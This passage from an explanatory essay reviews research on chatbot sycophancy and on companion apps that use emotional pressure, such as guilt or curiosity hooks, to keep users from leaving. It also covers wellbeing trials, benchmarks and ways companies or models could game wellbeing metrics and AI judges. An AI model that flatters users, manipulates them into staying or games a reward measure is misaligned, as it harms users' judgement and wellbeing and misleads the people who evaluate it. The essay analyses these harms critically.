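| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The AI that made people less willing to repair a relationship therefore got better ratings and would probably have had more return visits. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read supportive replies from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read critical ones.

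Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like such replies because they want to think of themselves as good and fair, and a supportive answer lets them do so without changing anything. Participants also trusted the supportive AI more. Many described it as objective or honest, and in one experiment its support influenced people more if they saw it as objective. People seem to have taken agreement as a sign of good judgement, so asking them to rate quality instead of enjoyment wouldn't solve the problem. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't reduce its influence on them.

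In the third experiment of the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants therefore preferred approval to condemnation, which is only limited evidence that they would prefer flattery to tactful honesty. Some of them may also have been right about their own conflicts, which no outsider had judged. Because every participant received a reply, the experiments can't show whether the advice left people worse off than no advice would have.

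### Newer models and an unexpected result

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who received no advice, and its results are more reassuring. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans a range of decisions, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before the final decision, some chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, some chatted with a version told to be more supportive, and the rest had no chat.

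The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Participants with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, although absorbing the chatbot's bias should have moved them further apart. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite result. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chats still contained useful facts and counterarguments, and that people used to flattery allow for it. The more supportive version reduced this convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no chat.

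Participants also found the more supportive version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker. If this is typical, a company that optimised for approval would eventually have to stop adding flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with the market by sending the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The ordinary version of their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This counts against the idea that competition pushes every company towards more and more flattery, but it doesn't suggest that the problem was disappearing.

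The two studies are consistent if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. Cheng and colleagues compared support with condemnation, which would be on the rising part of that curve, while Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that already flattered users a lot. The level of agreement people like most could still be higher than the level that serves them best. The studies also covered different topics, and people may discount flattery about an investment more easily than reassurance about a quarrel. A three-minute chat also reveals little about someone who has confided in the same assistant for months.

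Results also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared responses to the same prompts from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in their ordinary apps and through their developer interfaces (APIs). Sycophancy sometimes differed between the two, so API tests may not reflect what ordinary users see.

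### Keeping people from saying goodbye

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or partners. Most make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they profit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, users signalled that they were about to leave with an explicit goodbye in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations, and more often in long ones.

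The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two coders classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and counted those that used emotional pressure:

| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
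| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, and describing a physical attempt to stop the user from going.

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, after which people could leave or continue for up to ten minutes:

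| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaining about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Every form of pressure kept people longer, mainly out of curiosity, especially about the "one more thing", or anger, which led people to send a few sharp replies. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who wrote back, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent answered politely, apparently to avoid being rude to a chatbot. A company that counted messages would record all these replies as engagement.

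Part of the effect may arise because people normally respond to a question or an unfinished thought, whereas a friendly farewell needs no answer. The experiment didn't include a reply that asked a harmless question. The test of the apps also doesn't show why they answered as they did. Their developers may have trained the models for engagement, or the models may have picked up melodrama from fiction. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, does show that a companion app can let people leave without trying to keep them talking.

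The tactics may also backfire. In a final experiment, they made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. A company that looked only at session length would keep such replies. One that looked at retention over several months might drop them, but it would have less reason to drop the curiosity hook, which held people longest and angered few of them.

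### When approval is deserved

People often approve of an answer because it helped them. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer that ignored such clicks would miss many real faults. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct solution. People who used AI at least weekly found the chats more useful than others did, and the advice narrowed the gap between them more, so their return visits seem at least partly justified by the help they get.

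Users may also value warmth that a safety team would rather reduce. When the less validating GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let people choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". Its decision to retire GPT-4o brought further backlash in 2026, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026).

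The complaints might mean that OpenAI had taken away something good, or that the old model had made people dependent on it. We can't tell which from the complaints, because using a chatbot may have partly shaped the preferences of the people who miss it, as with Bob's taste for conspiracy theories.

Warmth and sycophancy are different, though training can link them. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* whose title says that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. However, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately, and found that a friendlier tone did not change how a reply affected people's view of the conflict. A developer could therefore try to keep the warmth while training against unearned agreement, but it would have to measure the two separately, because a thumbs-up rating combines them.

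### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

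The law does not restrict what operators optimise for. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. An operator can therefore comply with the law while training its chatbot to increase session length. The break reminder also comes late for a problem that De Freitas and colleagues found after four exchanges.

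Washington's HB 2225, a 2026 law that takes effect in January 2027, deals with engagement more directly, but only for minors. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques, including simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave and praising users excessively to prolong use. A regulator could check for simulated loneliness or guilt much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by sending an app several hundred goodbyes and counting the manipulative replies. Excessive praise is harder to check because someone has to decide how much praise the user had earned.

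## What happens when wellbeing itself becomes the target

Washington's law restricts some ways of keeping minors in a conversation, but companies still decide what to optimise and could choose wellbeing instead of engagement. Pinterest's *The wellbeing edit* (2026), a press release about its teenage users, describes the company as "designing for quality over time spent".

To optimise wellbeing, a company has to measure it, for example with a survey score, a clinical scale or an automated rating of conversations. Any such measure is still a proxy, though probably a closer one than a count of clicks, and closer proxies did less harm in Karwowski's simulations. But many of these measures depend on what users say about themselves, and a product can change what users say without improving their lives.

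| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How optimising it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-product survey | How the people who answer feel at that moment | People who ignore the question or have left | The company asks at flattering moments |
| Clinical scale | A defined problem, such as loneliness, in a form that allows comparison with non-users | Problems outside the scale | The product coaches users towards better answers |
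| Time limit | How much of the day the product takes up | What the time was for, and what replaces it | Users switch to another app, or sessions become shorter but more compulsive |
| Automated rating of conversations | Signs of distress, support or dependence in the text | Whatever users don't type | The chatbot learns the phrases that score well |
| Benchmark | How a model responds to set situations | Real users and long relationships | Developers train on similar situations |

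### A higher score with nobody better off

Suppose a product has 1,000 users. Half would rate their wellbeing at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, so the average is 6. The company asks users for this rating just after pleasant moments, such as a friendly exchange, and gets 400 answers from the happier half and 100 from the other. The average answer is (400 × 8 + 100 × 4)/500, or 7.2. Nobody is better off, although every answer is honest. A team could get this result without meaning to cheat, by trying the question at several moments and keeping the one with the highest average.

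If the company had an earlier score for everyone, it could give the happy and unhappy halves equal weight and bring the average back to 6. This works only if the 100 unhappy people who answered feel much like the 400 who didn't.

Users who leave are harder to account for. If 250 of the unhappier half quit, the average among the remaining 750 rises to 6.7 even if all of them answer. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab describes a similar bias in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers* (2026). Members of a Reddit community for people with AI partners often say they have become less lonely, but anyone who was unhappy with an AI partner may have deleted it and left the group.

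Campbell foresaw more deliberate distortion in 1976. He expected American governments to evaluate local services with opinion surveys, and thought residents would know what the surveys were for. Local political organisations would then campaign for particular answers, as they do for votes, and some people would try the equivalent of ballot stuffing. He also expected some respondents to exaggerate their complaints or copy the published results of earlier surveys. He still thought surveys would be useful with the right safeguards, and wanted researchers to start work on these before the problems arose.

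Chatbot users could do the same if they knew that their answers decided the chatbot's future. People who wanted an old model back might rate their wellbeing under the new one as low as possible. A companion character could also try to raise its ratings by telling users how much a good one would mean to it.

Clinical scales are harder to skew by choosing when people answer, because their questions cover a person's life more generally. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, for example, people rate how often they feel that each of 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone", describes them. But if a company trained a chatbot to improve this score, the chatbot could tell users every evening how close the two of them were. That would resemble what the Texarkana contractors did when they taught pupils the answers to particular test questions.

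### What the trials found

OpenAI and MIT ran one of the largest trials of how chatbot use affects wellbeing scores, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

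The table shows the differences in people's final scores, after allowing for their scores at the start:

| Outcome (range of the scale) | Engaging voice instead of text | More daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | +0.03, not significant | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.04 | +0.04 |

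These differences are small compared with the initial standard deviation of participants' loneliness scores, which was 0.77. The daily-use figures are also weak evidence that long conversations cause loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

The researchers chose who got which voice, but their estimates compare people with the same daily use, and the engaging voice increased use from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2. Four minutes a day was therefore average for someone typing but light for someone talking to the engaging voice, so the comparison is no longer fully random.

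Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. A company would have counted this as a success if it tracked only loneliness, or as a failure if it tracked only socialising. It could not have attributed either change to the chatbot, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

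Later trials had better comparison groups. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behaviour. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered the final questions a month later.

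At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health. A survey after the first conversation would therefore have favoured versions whose appeal faded as people grew more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically train on, overstate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

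In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 participants spent ten minutes a day for 21 days using either the companion app Replika or word games. The researchers found no significant overall difference in social health or loneliness between the two groups. A trial of that size could easily miss effects as small as those Fang and colleagues reported. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships with friends and family, but the researchers did not control who saw it that way.

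Taking AI away has the clearest effect on loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, and blocked more than thirty of them with software. About half the participants stopped for 14 days. The rest, the control group, stopped for one day so that both groups would have similar expectations and be about equally likely to drop out.

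Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw people in person more often (by 0.18). Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to AI. Their mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly, so a company that tracked only mood would have seen no sign that its product was replacing human contact.

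These results also raise doubts about time limits. People who had spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, whereas those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become part of people's routines over time. If so, a daily limit might not address the main problem, because it can take only thirty seconds to ask ChatGPT instead of a colleague. But everyone in the study used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and was willing to stop for money, so the results may not apply to lighter or more dependent users.

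Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which could have influenced their answers. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported much less AI use than the control group reported, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Fewer people shared records than answered the survey, so the two results may not conflict, but relying on self-reports alone would be unwise.

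Much less is known about longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and reports that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey, and the statistical correction for those who didn't depends on assumptions about them.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for chatbots that deliver structured therapy, which can reduce symptoms in the short term. It rates the evidence that companion chatbots help as emerging or preliminary. Researchers have documented dependence and loss of human contact in some groups, but have not yet measured how often chatbots cause them in the population.

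### Why lonely users don't settle the question

In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link.

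An invented example shows how misleading the link could be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of the lonely people and a quarter of the rest try an AI companion, and it doesn't change how lonely anyone is. That gives 325 users, a share close to that in the survey, and 46 per cent of them are lonely, compared with 22 per cent of non-users.

Suppose the companion cures 30 of the 150 lonely users. Of all users, 37 per cent are still lonely, so the product looks harmful even though it has only helped. If regulators judged companies by how lonely their users were, companies could most easily improve their results by discouraging lonely people from signing up. Employment offices did something similar when they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place.

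### What companies' figures count

Nobody can survey every user about distress, so developers use language models as classifiers to look for signs of it in conversations. OpenAI's researchers built a set of these classifiers for a study that accompanied the trial with MIT. The classifiers first check a conversation for broad patterns such as loneliness, vulnerability or dependence, and then look for more specific signs.

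Estimates of how much people use AI for emotional or social purposes depend heavily on whether they count messages or people. A study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues found 3.2 per cent in the conversations they collected, yet only a fifth of their participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. Both findings can be true, because people may talk to AI about their feelings now and then but ask it for practical help every day. A company that wanted to seem uninvolved in its users' emotional lives could therefore report the share of messages instead of the share of people.

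Rare problems are also hard to count accurately. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are in serious distress. A classifier detects 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else, or about 500 people. The company would report that 0.59 per cent of its users were in distress, nearly six times the true figure.

If the company required more explicit language, the classifier might detect only 50 of the 100 people in distress and wrongly flag another 50. The two errors would cancel out, so the reported figure would be exactly right, at 0.1 per cent. A company under pressure to report less distress could manipulate the metric by continuing to tighten the definition. It could also train its chatbot to change the subject when someone seemed upset, which would be worse because people who needed help would be less likely to ask for it.

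Outsiders can examine a published classifier, but they can't check a company's totals without access to private conversations. Donated conversations allow a partial check, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, though people who donate them may differ from those who don't. The trial with MIT gave university researchers more access than usual, but four of its eleven authors worked for OpenAI.

Even an accurate rating of a chatbot's replies may be a poor guide to how users fare. Using automated classifiers, Fang and colleagues found empathy in 47 per cent of the text chatbot's messages, 43 per cent of the engaging voice chatbot's and 29 per cent of the neutral voice chatbot's. But at the same level of daily use, people who typed ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than people who used either voice version. A company that chose the version with the most empathetic replies would have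 picked text. The classifier results were exploratory and the differences in outcomes were small, so they show only that more empathy isn't necessarily better, not that it is harmful.

### Benchmarks for wellbeing

Developers can also test a model before anyone uses it. HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, consists of 800 situations, such as pressure in an unhealthy relationship or a teenager's worries about body image. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, it covers qualities including honesty, safety, longer-term wellbeing and respect for users' attention. It tests models under three conditions, including one in which they are instructed to disregard people's wellbeing.

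ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that the 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67 per cent turned harmful when told to ignore users' interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 remained supportive. Bellan's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (2025) describes how the benchmark's makers used three AI models as judges and scored some answers by hand. Two of the four supportive models were also judges, and may have favoured answers like their own.

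This is a useful test of whether a short instruction can remove a model's safeguards, but it is less informative about ordinary use, when nobody gives that instruction. HumaneBench also assesses only single replies, and one of its developers accepts in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that finding out whether a model fosters dependence requires following people over time.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had a language model play teenagers and adults in longer, six-turn conversations with ten leading models. A second language model judged the transcripts against 809 criteria. For example, a model passes if it guides a student towards a solution and fails if it does the work without teaching anything. Across 48,540 conversations, models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant tests and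 avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent.

Human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison of models, but a developer who used the judge's scores to train a model would be optimising a measure that experts dispute one time in six. The model could learn to produce replies that the judge wrongly approves, as language models did with the reward models in Gao's experiments. It might end every answer by suggesting that the user talk to a friend, even when that made no sense.

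Many benchmarks have received less scrutiny. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks in which only 16 per cent of the papers used any statistical test of the benchmark's properties, and more than a fifth never defined what they claimed to measure. A precise wellbeing score means little if the benchmark's makers haven't defined wellbeing.

### Following whole conversations

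Chatbot replies that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes a night in January and five hours a night in March, sleeping less and seeing fewer friends. If every reply is polite, accurate and sympathetic, a system that rates replies one at a time will not detect the problem.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au-Yeung et al., 2026) proposes that researchers assess the whole course of a conversation. They would record when a chatbot first confirms a delusion, whether it later does so more strongly, and whether a safety message has a lasting effect on its replies. The paper also proposes comparing short tests with much longer, more realistic conversations to find out what the short ones miss.

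Morrin and colleagues argue that even complete transcripts are not enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. They say researchers should also ask people afterwards how certain they feel, whether they are open to contrary evidence and how much they want to continue, and then track their sleep and behaviour. In the longer term, they want people to be able to donate their conversations for researchers to link to health records.

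Much of a chatbot's influence happens after the conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Transcripts of those conversations would not show whether the advice worked out.

The proposal by Morrin and colleagues is untested, would be expensive and would require very sensitive data. A company could also game a score for whole conversations, for example by inserting a safety message every 20 turns, but faking better sleep months later would be harder.

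### Possible safeguards

A company could keep one measure out of optimisation. It might train its chatbot on ratings and choose new versions by whether users complete their tasks. A separate team would survey users about loneliness twice a year and never pass the results to the people who design or train the model. If ratings rose while loneliness got worse, the company would know something was wrong.

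If the company rejects every version that fails the loneliness check, it starts selecting versions because they pass it. If a useless version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a company that tried 20 such versions would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed. To limit this, the company would have to use the check rarely or replace it from time to time, though replacing it makes comparisons over the years harder.

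Some evidence for this approach comes from programming, where Zhong and colleagues nearly ended successful cheating by hiding the tests, though this also made honest work somewhat worse. None of the wellbeing trials tested this approach.

Long-run comparison groups have a better record. A company can leave a random group of users on an older version for months, or pay some to stop using the product, and compare the groups' wellbeing. The comparison has to include people who have left, or the unhappiest will again disappear from the average. The groups must also be large, because the effects are small. A simple comparison needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 6,300 to detect half that difference. Studies of this size are easy for a company with millions of users, though expensive for a university. The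 bigger drawbacks for the company are the delay and the risk of withholding a real improvement from some users.

Such comparisons have already revealed effects that short tests would miss. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their lead over the reserved ones within a month, and YouTube found that a change that initially reduced watch time later increased it. Smaller products can be tested too, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of the wellbeing app Flourish with American college students. However, a comparison group only helps detect a problem, and the company must still be willing to give up growth to fix it.

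Outside auditors have less reason than a company to choose a measure that flatters it. ImpactBench lets clinicians, teachers and other experts propose criteria, and publishes its transcripts so that anyone can question a verdict. De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, and didn't need any company's permission to do so. Audits like these can expose bad behaviour, but the studies don't show that auditing makes users better off. Developers can also train on a public test, but keeping it secret makes it harder for outsiders to trust. An audit of users' health would need private data, which the company would probably have to help collect.

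The last option is to let users set their own goals, such as practising Spanish or spending no more than 20 minutes an evening with a companion. The company then doesn't have to decide what a good life is. But setting goals takes effort, and people rarely change settings, so those who most need a limit might never set one.

A company that reported how many users met their goals could also influence the goals. Suppose 40 per cent of users keep to a 20-minute limit. If the app suggested 60 minutes instead, 90 per cent might keep to it without anyone spending less time on the app. To avoid this, the company would have to let people choose a goal without suggesting a figure, and later ask whether they still wanted it. The trials so far have not tested this, because in all of them the researchers decided how long people should use AI or go without it.
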